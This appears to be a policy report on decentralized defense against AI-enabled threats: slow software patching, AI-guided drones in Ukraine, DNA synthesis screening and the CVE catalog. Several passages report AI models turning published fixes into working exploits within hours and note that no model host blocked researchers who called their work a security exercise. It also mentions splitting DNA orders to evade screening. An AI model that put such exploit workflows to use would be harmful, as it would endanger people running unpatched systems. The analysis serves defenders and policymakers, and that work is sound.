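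AI-assisted defenders did well here, but many websites could not benefit. News Wire's *PHP2Shell flaw, NCSC urges New Zealand websites to patch now* (2026) reports a scan of New Zealand sites on the day the fixes came out there. Most of the sites that displayed their PHP version had not installed the fix, which is unsurprising on the first day, but a third were running versions so old that no official fix existed. Their owners would have to upgrade, which can break a site's old code, and a small business may no longer know who wrote that code.

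The PHP project is short of staff. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that it has one full-time employee. Many of the organizations that depend on PHP are rich, but each can leave the work to someone else, as with other summation goods.

Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) imagines organizations using AI agents to find and patch flaws in software they bought, without waiting for the seller. But someone would still have to check that each patch works, and a hospital could hardly experiment on a machine that keeps patients alive. Owners of some old equipment also can't change its software. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn thinks that AI can now find and repair flaws across the industry, but that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes."

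### How a published fix helps attackers

A fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Until recently, turning that clue into an attack took rare skill and a lot of time. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

That delay has mostly disappeared. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. It also built eight exploits for the core of Windows, the slowest of which took 5.7 hours.

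Few people could use Mythos Preview, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of this open-weight model for Epoch AI. The test used fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. For each release, the model had up to 48 hours and could use only information available when that version came out. It built working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and the fastest took 12 hours. Each exploit would have let an attacker read files on a user's computer if the user just opened a web page.

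The $1,000 leaves out much of the work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation and early tests, and about as much on Chrome without success. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Still, no company that hosted the model blocked the work, although the researchers behaved just as real attackers would, except that they described it as a security exercise.

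Even careful Firefox users could not have protected themselves by updating, because the update did not exist yet. Mozilla can shorten the time between publishing a fix and sending the update by publishing fixes later or sending updates sooner, but it cannot do much about organizations that wait weeks to install them.

If an organization takes T days to install a fix and attackers take E days to exploit the flaw, the organization is exposed for T − E days, or not at all if E is larger. The table compares an exploit that takes a month with one that takes a day.

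| Time to install the fix | Days exposed if an exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 30 days | 0 | 29 |
| 90 days | 60 | 89 |
| Never | All after day 30 | All after day 1 |

Organizations that install fixes within a month lose the most, because they used to finish before attackers were ready. The slowest were already exposed for long periods, but attackers were often too busy to target them.

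As with ransomware, automation weakens that protection, and attackers can also reuse an exploit. An exploit that costs $1,000 and works on 10,000 unpatched computers costs 10 cents per computer. Anthropic points out that attackers still have to find the computers, reach them and avoid detection. But once AI makes those steps cheap too, a village school that could pay only a few hundred dollars becomes worth attacking.

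### When repairs cause the damage

Installing every fix at once has its own risks. Axios explains that security teams often test fixes first to avoid crashes, and that many fixes require shutting systems down for a while.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a series of failures in November 2026. On November 11, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had outages the following week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

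Officials blamed security patching for only one of these outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP warning had caused some systems, including at the NSA, to "not come back up" as expected. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days.

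The NSA's outage began on November 17, almost four weeks after the PHP fixes came out, and the agency called the work "scheduled routine maintenance," so it may not have rushed. The case suggests that patching can go wrong even when a rich organization has had weeks to prepare. A town with one part-time administrator would probably have found it harder to recover.

A rough calculation shows when a company should install a security fix without testing it first. Suppose an untested fix has a 2 percent chance of causing a $100,000 outage, and a week of testing would prevent this. Testing then saves $2,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $1 million and the daily chance of one is 0.01 percent, waiting a week costs about $700 on average, so the company should test first. If AI raises the daily chance to 0.1 percent, waiting costs about $7,000, so the company should install the fix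 immediately, even though it will have more outages than before.

Hospitals may have reason to install security updates more slowly than other organizations, because a failed update could cause an outage and delay treatment. Those that maintain usable paper procedures and spare systems can update faster, because a failure does less harm. But these preparations take staff time, which poor organizations lack.

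### Having suppliers do the work

The most promising remedies require little from the weak organization. Herr and colleagues want large technology companies to provide the most secure versions of their products at no extra charge, or with the cost covered for smaller firms, and to help customers configure them automatically. Two-factor authentication, for example, protects more people if it comes with the basic product than if each customer has to buy it and turn it on.

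Firefox is good evidence that a supplier can do a great deal for its users. When Mozilla fixed flaws in the browser with help from Mythos Preview, roughly 200 million users did not have to look for those flaws themselves. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes one flaw that fuzzers had missed for years. But Mozilla has money, engineers and a way to update its users' browsers. A company that no longer supports its old products cannot help their owners this way, and may have little reason to try.

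With cloud services, the provider also runs the software. In a talk summarized by Jisc, which provides technology services to British universities, Nather suggested helping weaker organizations move email and payroll to the cloud. The provider installs the fixes, so a school's part-time administrator no longer has to. But the school still needs to manage its passwords and its own computers, and a water utility can't move its pumps to the cloud. Herr and colleagues also warn that cloud services won't help much if important security features cost extra.

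### Free audits, subsidies and mutual aid

Free AI-assisted audits work best for widely used software, where one repair can protect many organizations. But Project Glasswing showed that audits also need people who can write and test the repairs.

Audits may even hurt organizations that patch slowly. Each flaw that an auditor finds leads to a public fix, which attackers can study. If attackers would never have found the flaw themselves, a clinic that doesn't install the fix is worse off. If attackers with the same AI would soon have found it anyway, the audit does the clinic little harm and helps everyone who does update. Attackers become more likely to find flaws themselves as models improve, and open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only months. So the risk to slow patchers is a better argument for helping them update than for leaving flaws alone.

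Public subsidies can pay for that help, but the amounts have been small. Herr and colleagues describe a US program that gave state and local governments about $1 billion over four years. The country has roughly 90,000 local governments, so even if the states had kept none of the money, each local government would have received less than $2,800 a year on average. That amount could not pay for a security specialist, though it might cover part of a shared service. Herr and colleagues therefore recommend subsidizing basic services such as email filtering and secure file transfer. Nather also supports discussing subsidized services, but warns that "simply throwing money and training at the problem won't solve it."

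Organizations can also help one another. Suppose 20 towns share a repair team that can restore two towns at a time and needs two weeks for each pair. If each town has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious attack in a year, the team can expect an average of one call a year and will usually be free. But if an attacker uses one PHP flaw against all 20 at once, the last two towns will wait 18 weeks for help to begin. Mutual aid therefore works well against scattered attacks but poorly against the automated campaigns that AI makes easier. Public bodies that share warnings can help towns act before an attack, but someone still has to install the fix.

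### Making suppliers pay

Liability would partly make up for small customers' lack of influence over suppliers. A clinic can't persuade a large supplier to support its old equipment for longer, but the supplier might do so if it had to pay for break-ins that a reasonable update would have prevented. Suppose maintaining an old product costs $2 million a year and would prevent break-ins that cost 1,000 clinics $5,000 each. Maintenance would save the clinics $5 million, but the supplier has no financial reason to provide it unless it must pay for their losses or the clinics buy the support together.

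Suppliers would raise prices to cover some of the cost of liability, which could push poor customers toward older or unsupported products. A clinic would also have to afford a lawsuit and prove which flaw caused its loss, so liability would work better if clinics could sue as a group or a regulator could act for them. Liability would do little to secure free software such as PHP, because its volunteers could quit, although companies that sell products built on PHP could reasonably bear some of the liability.

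### Depending on a few providers

Secure products, cloud hosting and shared services mostly work by moving security to a few large companies. Those companies then decide when to update millions of computers, which makes defense much less decentralized, though it isn't central control of AI.

A mistake by one security company can disrupt many organizations at once. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to the software that protects their computers. No attack was involved, but Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Although CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

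Central providers can still be safer on average. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 5 percent chance of a serious failure every year when they run their own systems. About 50 will fail in a typical year, but usually at different times, so they can send patients to their neighbors. If one provider runs all 1,000 systems and has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure each year, the average falls to 10 clinic failures a year. But when the provider fails, all the clinics fail on the same day and can't help each other.

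Providers can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a few customers first and waiting to see whether anything breaks. CrowdStrike's mistake would have done much less harm if it had done this. But the customers updated last stay exposed for longer, and the Epoch AI experiment suggests that half a day may be enough for an attacker. A provider might therefore wait a few hours for an urgent fix and several days for a routine one. Customers can also keep offline backups and a way to work without the provider.

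Dependence is harder to avoid in poorer countries. Will Townsend, an analyst quoted by Cisco, says many small businesses in developing economies lack the knowledge or resources even to begin assessing their security. Cisco suggests refurbished equipment as an affordable improvement. This could help an organization whose current equipment is even older, but manufacturers may stop providing fixes for refurbished equipment sooner than for new equipment.

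Cloud services avoid that problem, but their foreign customers depend on another country's companies and government. A hospital outside the United States that relied on an American AI service for its security could lose access in one evening, as Anthropic's customers abroad did in June 2026. An open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers would be a useful backup, if the hospital could afford the computers and someone to run them.

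## Can distributed defenses stop cheap AI-guided drones?

To protect a power station from drones, someone has to notice each drone and have a way to stop it nearby, which a software update can't provide. Drones are therefore a good physical test of decentralized defense, and Ukraine has faced that test on a very large scale. The main threat to its cities is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that flies into its target and explodes. Russia builds its own versions, which it calls Gerans.

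### What AI adds to a cheap drone

Many drones need a radio link to a pilot or signals from navigation satellites, and defenders can jam both. A drone with a camera and a small computer can run software that steers using the camera's images, so jamming may not stop it. Similar software can recognize a target that no pilot has picked out. It could also coordinate many drones to arrive together without a pilot for each one.

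Russia already has a version of the Geran-4 drone that uses machine vision to find targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. Lange, a drone developer, expects Russia to use video from its strikes to train large groups of drones to fly almost without human control.

Defenders also use AI. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes Ukrainian interceptors that guide themselves in the last stage of flight, so their operators need less skill. But a Ukrainian commander quoted in Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) said his pilots mostly flew by hand because the AI features sometimes failed. In 2026, the jet engines on Russian drones caused Ukraine more trouble than AI did.

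### How the layers work

Defenders first have to find the drone. Ukraine's network combines radar, cameras, infrared sensors and microphones that identify a Shahed by the sound of its piston engine and track its direction. Radio receivers can also locate a drone that is sending or receiving signals, but not one that flies without using radio. Each sensor covers a small area, so combining their data makes the network much more useful.

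Several weapons can then stop the drone:

- **Jamming** blocks the drone's control link or navigation signals. One jammer can affect every drone in range, but it does little against a drone that steers by camera.
- **Interceptor drones** chase the attacker and ram it or explode beside it. The Ukrainian Sting flies at more than 300 km/h and can reach targets about 25 km away.
- **Guns** on trucks are cheap to fire but have a short range. Russia has responded by flying its drones higher, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025).
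- **Missiles** from the ground or from fighter aircraft can catch faster targets, but they are expensive and scarce.

Nets and shelters work even if defenders fail to shoot down any drones. A net over a road or a transformer can catch a small drone, though it would do little against a Shahed's much heavier warhead. Shelters save lives but don't protect the building above, and people need enough warning to reach them.

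Faster drones weaken several layers of defense at once. A propeller-driven Geran-2 flies at about 185 km/h and takes eight minutes to cross the Sting's 25 km range. A jet-powered Geran-4 can reach 500 km/h and cross it in three minutes. The Sting can't catch the jet from behind, and a head-on attack leaves almost no time to correct a mistake. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that gun crews may have as little as six seconds to react instead of about a minute.

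### How many drones get through

Russia launched 15,933 Shaheds in the three months of summer 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's new jet-powered Shahed drones can now hunt moving targets*. Launches of all drones peaked at nearly 7,500 in May 2026. By then Ukraine had enough interceptors to stop about 95 percent of the drones at its best, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*.

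Russia then switched to jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that it launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, compared with about 180 in all of 2025. In September it launched 2,730, and Ukraine stopped only 55 percent of them, according to President Zelensky, whom Fenbert (2026) cites in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. Ukraine's interception rate then recovered steadily, according to later figures in the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* and Vivdych's (2026) *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

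| Period in 2026 | Jets stopped | Other drones stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | Not given | Fenbert |
| October | 66% | 89% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% | Vivdych |
| Early December | 80% | 95 to 100% | Fenbert |

The figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in reporting success. Even if the figures are right, Ukrainians are not much safer from jets than they were in September. About 300 jets a week got through then, and 255 still got through in the late November week because Russia was launching far more of them.

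Ukraine's methods have changed too. In early 2026 interceptor drones brought down a third of the aerial targets Ukraine destroyed, and in February they brought down more than 70 percent of the Shaheds destroyed over Kyiv. Ukraine relies much more on aircraft against jets. Its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that F-16s were bringing down 40 percent of the jets and that the air force was short of missiles for its planes.

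Cheap interceptors also can't stop ballistic missiles. Ukraine intercepted only 26, or 8 percent, of Russia's ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*. An attacker that has such missiles can use them when its drones fail.

### What it costs to stop a drone

A Shahed drone costs Russia as little as $35,000, while a Patriot missile costs more than $3 million, so a defender who fires a Patriot at a Shahed spends about 85 times as much as the attacker. Interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, and Zelensky has said they succeed over 60 percent of the time.

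Suppose Russia launches 100 Shaheds for $3.5 million. Interceptors cost $4,000 each and hit 60 percent of the time, and crews have time for three attempts at each Shahed. The share they stop is

1 − 0.4^3 = 93.6 percent.

The defenders use an average of 1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 = 1.56 interceptors per Shahed, so the whole defense costs about $624,000, less than a fifth of the cost of the attack.

About six Shaheds still get through. If each does $500,000 of damage (an invented figure), the defender loses another $3.2 million, bringing its total cost to slightly more than Russia spent. The defense is still well worth its cost, because without it the damage would have been $50 million. Comparing only the prices of the two drones leaves out both the damage the defense prevented and the damage that still occurred.

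Russia could do more damage for the same money with jet-powered drones, even though each one costs more. Meduza reports estimates that they cost several times as much as the older Gerans. At four times the price, the same $3.5 million buys 25 drones instead of 100. But if the jets are so fast that crews get one attempt at each instead of three, ten get through and do $5 million of damage.

Real interceptors may miss more often than the example assumes. In February 2026 they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, or about one for every four flights. If every flight had used a $4,000 interceptor, each success would have cost about $17,000, still half the price of a Shahed. Zelensky estimates the cost at about $10,000, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds"*. None of these figures seems to include radar and crews. Ukraine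 also wastes interceptors on decoys, which make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks.

The value of the drone's target determines which weapon is worth using. At 60 percent accuracy, a $4,000 interceptor is worth launching at any drone likely to do more than about $6,700 of damage. A $3 million missile that never missed would be worth firing only to prevent more than $3 million of harm. Protecting a full apartment building easily justifies firing one, but a country with few of them also has to consider that it may need that missile later against a ballistic missile.

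### How decentralized Ukraine's defense is

Small groups handle much of Ukraine's defense against drones. Ukrainian units order interceptors directly from manufacturers through an online marketplace, and at least one unit builds its own models to resist Russian jamming. By early 2026, Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, according to Just Security. Civilians also train to shoot down drones. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) mentions a former deputy infrastructure minister learning this at a range north of Kyiv.

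But these groups depend heavily on the state. Pilots usually decide where to fly using radar tracks, acoustic reports and a national battle-management system. Crews pass a target from one to the next as it crosses their areas. Without this shared information, each crew would have to find a fast drone on its own, and several might chase the same one while another went past. Someone also has to keep Ukrainian aircraft out of the way. The state runs the marketplace, pays for most of the equipment and flies the F-16s, which need missiles from abroad.

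Private companies can also be single points of failure. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX cut off Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using illegally. But some Ukrainian units on the same network also lost their connections and could not intercept drones.

The switch to jet-powered drones shows that local designers can prepare for a new threat before national leaders do. An engineer told the Kyiv Independent that the jets had appeared slowly enough to give designers warning, and that his team already had prototypes fast enough to meet them. Yet Harasym and colleagues write that Ukraine's political and military leaders failed to anticipate the change. The government later supported 12 technologies for fast interceptors with grants of up to €150,000 each from an EU program. Decentralized makers had designs early, but they could not pay for thousands of interceptors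 and the radar to guide them.

### Who may stop a drone in peacetime

An airport or stadium can't defend itself against drones the way a Ukrainian brigade does. In the United States, jamming a drone can break communications law, and shooting one down can break the law against destroying aircraft. Until recently, only some federal agencies were allowed to do either.

The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended this power to state and local police and prison services. A rule issued in July 2026 allows officers to detect and track drones after an online course. To disable one, they need two weeks of training at an FBI center in Alabama. They must also use approved equipment and notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within five minutes of switching it on. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports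 that the center had trained only 61 officers by July 1. Contractors can't qualify, so a stadium's private guards have to call the police.

Even detection is legally uncertain for private owners. A power station may use cameras, microphones and radar, but receiving a drone's radio signals might count as illegal interception. The US Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to settle the question. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, note that a proposed FAA rule would require sites to receive such signals if they want flight restrictions.

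Jammers can disrupt phones, emergency radios and aircraft as well as drones, which is a good reason not to let every owner use one. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, wants even the police to begin with a closely monitored trial, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Shooting drones down is also dangerous, because stray bullets can hit people and a drone shot down over a full stadium falls on the crowd, perhaps with its explosives. Taking over the drone's controls and landing it is much safer and best suited to a crowded place, but it needs a radio link. An AI-guided drone may not have one, so this method may not work against it.

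European rules on who may bring down drones vary. In October 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill that would let police shoot down drones in cases of acute danger, according to Cyprus Mail's *Germany to allow police to shoot down drones* (2025). Energy Daily lists Britain, France, Romania and Lithuania among the countries that had also extended police powers. Some utilities now want to bring down drones themselves. Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026) reports that some governments are beginning to give companies such powers, but that it is often unclear who may order a response. Giving a power company these powers makes its defense faster and more decentralized, but a guard may have to decide within seconds whether a drone belongs to an attacker or to someone who flew it there by mistake.

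### Controlling parts instead

Governments could instead try to keep attackers from getting drones or their parts. This is difficult because most of the parts have ordinary uses. Motors, batteries and cameras also go into toys, tools and phones. The guidance software can run on a small computer, so export controls on the chips that train large AI models would do little to keep attackers from using it.

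Western parts still reach Russian drones despite sanctions. Euromaidan Press reports that the Geran-5 carries a Raspberry Pi, a small British computer popular with hobbyists. Shops sell these computers worldwide, so a buyer in a third country can easily resell them to Russia.

Jet engines are a more promising chokepoint. Each jet drone needs a small turbojet, which is expensive and hard to obtain, and Ukraine's military intelligence estimates that Russia builds about 3,000 of these drones a month. But the engines investigators have identified are Chinese. China has required export licenses for some drones and drone engines since 2023, but this has not cut Russia off. Early in 2026 a Chinese state-owned company also supplied 46 tonnes of raw material for the carbon fiber in Russian drones.

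A stricter Chinese policy could help a lot. In the earlier example, doubling the price of a jet would halve the number Russia could buy, so five would get through instead of ten. Ukraine would have to raise its interception rate from 60 to 80 percent to get the same result. However, controls on ordinary parts could hurt Ukraine more than Russia, because Ukraine's interceptors were developed from cheap hobby drones.

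### Registration and built-in limits

Peacetime rules mostly control how people use drones. American owners had registered more than a million by December 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). Most registered drones must also broadcast an identity signal called Remote ID. Some manufacturers have added software that keeps drones out of restricted areas, though in January 2025 DJI, the largest, replaced most of these limits in the United States with warnings.

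None of this stops a determined attacker, who can build a drone without the software or switch off the signal. Other pilots get through too. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* reports that authorities recorded more than 600 drone incursions at American venues during the 2026 World Cup by June 20, even though intruders risked penalties of up to $100,000. Many of these pilots were probably careless rather than hostile.

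The rules still help defenders, because if most harmless pilots identify themselves or stay away, police can concentrate on the few drones that do neither. Suppose 100 drones approach a stadium in a season and one is hostile. If Remote ID lets police quickly rule out 90 of the harmless ones, they have ten to investigate instead of 100.

### A state at war and a lone attacker

A state like Russia can make its own explosives, buy parts through intermediaries and replace thousands of drones a month. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to documents Zelensky described. Controls on parts can make Russia's drone campaign smaller and more expensive but can't end it, so Ukraine needs defenses whatever other countries restrict. Those defenses have kept the country functioning,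 but attacks still do terrible damage. One at the end of August killed at least 38 people, and strikes on warehouses left some supermarket shelves in Kyiv bare, according to NPR's *Russia's jet-powered drones bring empty Kyiv supermarket shelves and rattle Ukrainians*.

A lone attacker may launch a single drone at a place nobody expected. If a country had 2,000 sites worth guarding, and each needed a crew and equipment costing $500,000 a year, guarding them all would cost $1 billion a year, and the attacker could still choose an unguarded site. Police can protect a few major events with such crews, but not every school and market.

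Control works better than distributed defense against cheap AI-guided drones, especially control of explosives. Most countries already restrict explosives, and a lone attacker has no arms factory to make them in. A small drone without explosives can still endanger an airliner, but it is much less likely to kill many people in a crowd. Restricting explosives also protects every possible target at once, including those that can't afford radar.

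Sabotage backed by a hostile state is harder to handle than a lone attack, because the state can supply the explosives. Experts quoted by The Strategist worry that the operator could be more than 1,000 km from the target, where police could not easily arrest them. European utilities that fear such attacks therefore have a better case for their own sensors and interceptors than most stadiums do. A power station also can't move, and losing it could cut off heating for a whole city in winter.

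## What central coordination does decentralized defense need?

Ukraine's interceptor crews can order their own drones, but they rely on a national network to find targets. Hospitals, software makers and DNA suppliers also depend on things none of them could easily provide alone, such as a shared list of software flaws or early warning of an outbreak.

A central authority can stop people from having a capability by forbidding it, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5. If the authority fails, whatever it held back can spread. A central service instead gives people something to use in their own defense, such as a standard, a shared list, a warning system or a fund. Its users keep their own defenses if it fails, though these usually work less well. The two can overlap, because a government may make a service compulsory.

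| Defense | What is central | What is dispersed | Who mainly pays | If the center fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | List of dangerous sequences, tests of screening software | Suppliers check orders and customers | Suppliers, with public money for the list and tests | Careful suppliers continue, others may not |
| Software repair | Catalog of known flaws | Software makers fix flaws, users install the fixes | US government for the catalog, companies for most repairs | Old entries remain, but new flaws lack a common name |
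| Threat sharing | Warning centers, legal protection | Companies detect and report attacks | Mostly members | Each company sees mainly the attacks on itself |
| Outbreak monitoring | Common methods, pooled data | Sewage plants, clinics and laboratories take samples | Mostly governments | Some local testing continues, but results are hard to compare |
| Indoor air | Ventilation standard | Owners install and run equipment | Owners | Existing filters keep running |

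### How suppliers check DNA orders

Biologists often send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. Someone trying to make a virus from its published sequence might need to do the same. Suppliers therefore use software to compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. The 2024 US framework required them to flag DNA whose closest match belonged to a regulated pathogen or toxin (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

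A flagged order may be harmless, since vaccine researchers need dangerous sequences too. So suppliers also check the customer. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, asks suppliers to verify that everyone who receives a dangerous sequence is legitimate, and to keep records.

Screening nucleic acid orders is close to a weakest-link good, because a buyer doesn't have to deceive a careful supplier if a careless one will sell the same thing. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers publicly show that they screen, though others may screen without announcing it. Many suppliers in poorer countries are not required to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue.

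In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) write that their organization, the funder Sentinel Bio, hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen orders and 90 percent will recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80 percent screen and that nine in ten of those would stop a dangerous order. A buyer who tried to order a dangerous sequence from a randomly chosen supplier would be stopped 72 percent of the time. But 140 of 700 suppliers would still not screen, and a buyer who knew of one could order from it without being stopped.

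Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave malicious buyers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. This is hard to combine with a public list of approved suppliers, which helps honest laboratories but also lets malicious buyers see which suppliers are not on it.

A shared channel for reporting refusals can also add a great deal of protection, even if the software gets no better. In the same example, a buyer who can try again after a refusal has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in three random attempts (1 − 0.72^3). If the first refusal brings the police, the chance stays at 28 percent.

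### Split orders and machines that print DNA

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, worries that a terrorist could divide a dangerous DNA sequence among several suppliers. Each supplier sees only its own orders, but a screening service that worked for many suppliers could compare their orders and might detect the divided sequence. The service would also hold the research secrets of thousands of laboratories, which would make it a valuable target for thieves.

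Benchtop synthesizers make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier reads the sequence unless the machine sends it to one. Monrad and colleagues think these machines need to be secured, but they know of nobody working on it full-time.

Tests have found gaps in DNA suppliers' existing checks. In 2024, MIT researchers overseen by Esvelt obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from several commercial suppliers. A 2025 paper in *Science*, described in WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026), found that AI design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that suppliers' software did not reliably detect. The researchers also wrote patches that improved detection. Central coordination helps here because one laboratory can find a gap and send the fix to every supplier.

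Fixes to DNA synthesis screening may not keep up. Monrad and colleagues write that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new laboratory techniques, and that AI agents may defeat many current checks unless suppliers improve them. They remain optimistic, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less reliable.

### New screening rules and who escapes them

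On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run a job only if a verified screener has authorized it, apart from limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

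The synthesis screening policy takes full effect in October 2027. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with mock attacks, while the health department publishes the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST's list and tests are a service, but the policy also forbids federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers not on the approved list, which is central control of DNA, though not of AI models.

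Private laboratories and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that many benchtop machines are already in use and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to replace them or buy them back. She also said that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from anyone, so screening can't be the only protection.

Two bills in Congress would go further. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers. NTI wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and cover every supplier, whether or not its customers receive federal funding.

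Britain has had only guidance since 2024, but ministers are considering a law that would make suppliers check customers and report suspicious orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with common rules that would also cover benchtop machines, as White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains. The same act deals with medicines, and ministers disagree over how long drug companies should keep their monopolies, as Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported in June. That dispute could delay the biosecurity rules, which few ministers oppose.

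American screening rules may still spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that suppliers abroad may adopt screening to keep access to the US market. A foreign company that wants to sell to American universities might find it simplest to screen all its customers. A supplier that sells only in its own country has no such incentive.

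The US system for screening nucleic acid orders has already failed once. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later tied screening to research funding, but that an executive order in May 2025 left the requirement in doubt. Officials missed the 90-day deadline to revise or replace the rules by 15 months. Much of the protection did not depend on the rule, because members of an industry consortium screen customers and orders voluntarily. The new policy has a similar weakness, because NIST must do its part "subject to the availability of funding." Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

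### A common name for every software flaw

Software repair needs less intrusive central coordination. Since 1999, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalog has given each publicly known flaw a number. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, logging code used in a huge number of programs. When a supplier announces a fix for CVE-2021-44228, a hospital can search its computers for that number and be sure it is looking for the same flaw.

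MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the catalog with funding from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hundreds of software companies, research groups and national agencies assign most of the numbers, each within its own area and under shared rules. The catalog can't stop anyone from using a program or looking for flaws in it.

Software flaws usually become public through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software maker privately and allows time for a fix, often 90 days. They then publish the flaw and the fix together. This is mostly a custom, and it works because researchers get credit for their discoveries and software makers get time to protect their users.

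On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its contract for running the catalog would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. If it had expired, the old entries would have stayed available and companies could still have fixed their products. But new flaws might soon have had several names or none, and defenders would have lost time working out whether two warnings described the same problem.

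The scare led others to prepare substitutes. Members of the catalog's board announced a foundation to take it over, and the European Union opened its own vulnerability database. Luxembourg's computer emergency team proposed a system in which independent bodies issue numbers without a central office. Several catalogs are safer than one if each lists the others' numbers for the same flaw, but otherwise every hospital has to match the numbers itself.

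AI now strains the catalog more than a missed payment did. The catalog published about 40,000 flaws in 2024, while Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in under two months of 2026. Not all of these need their own entry, since companies often fix several related flaws under one number, but the work could still grow quickly.

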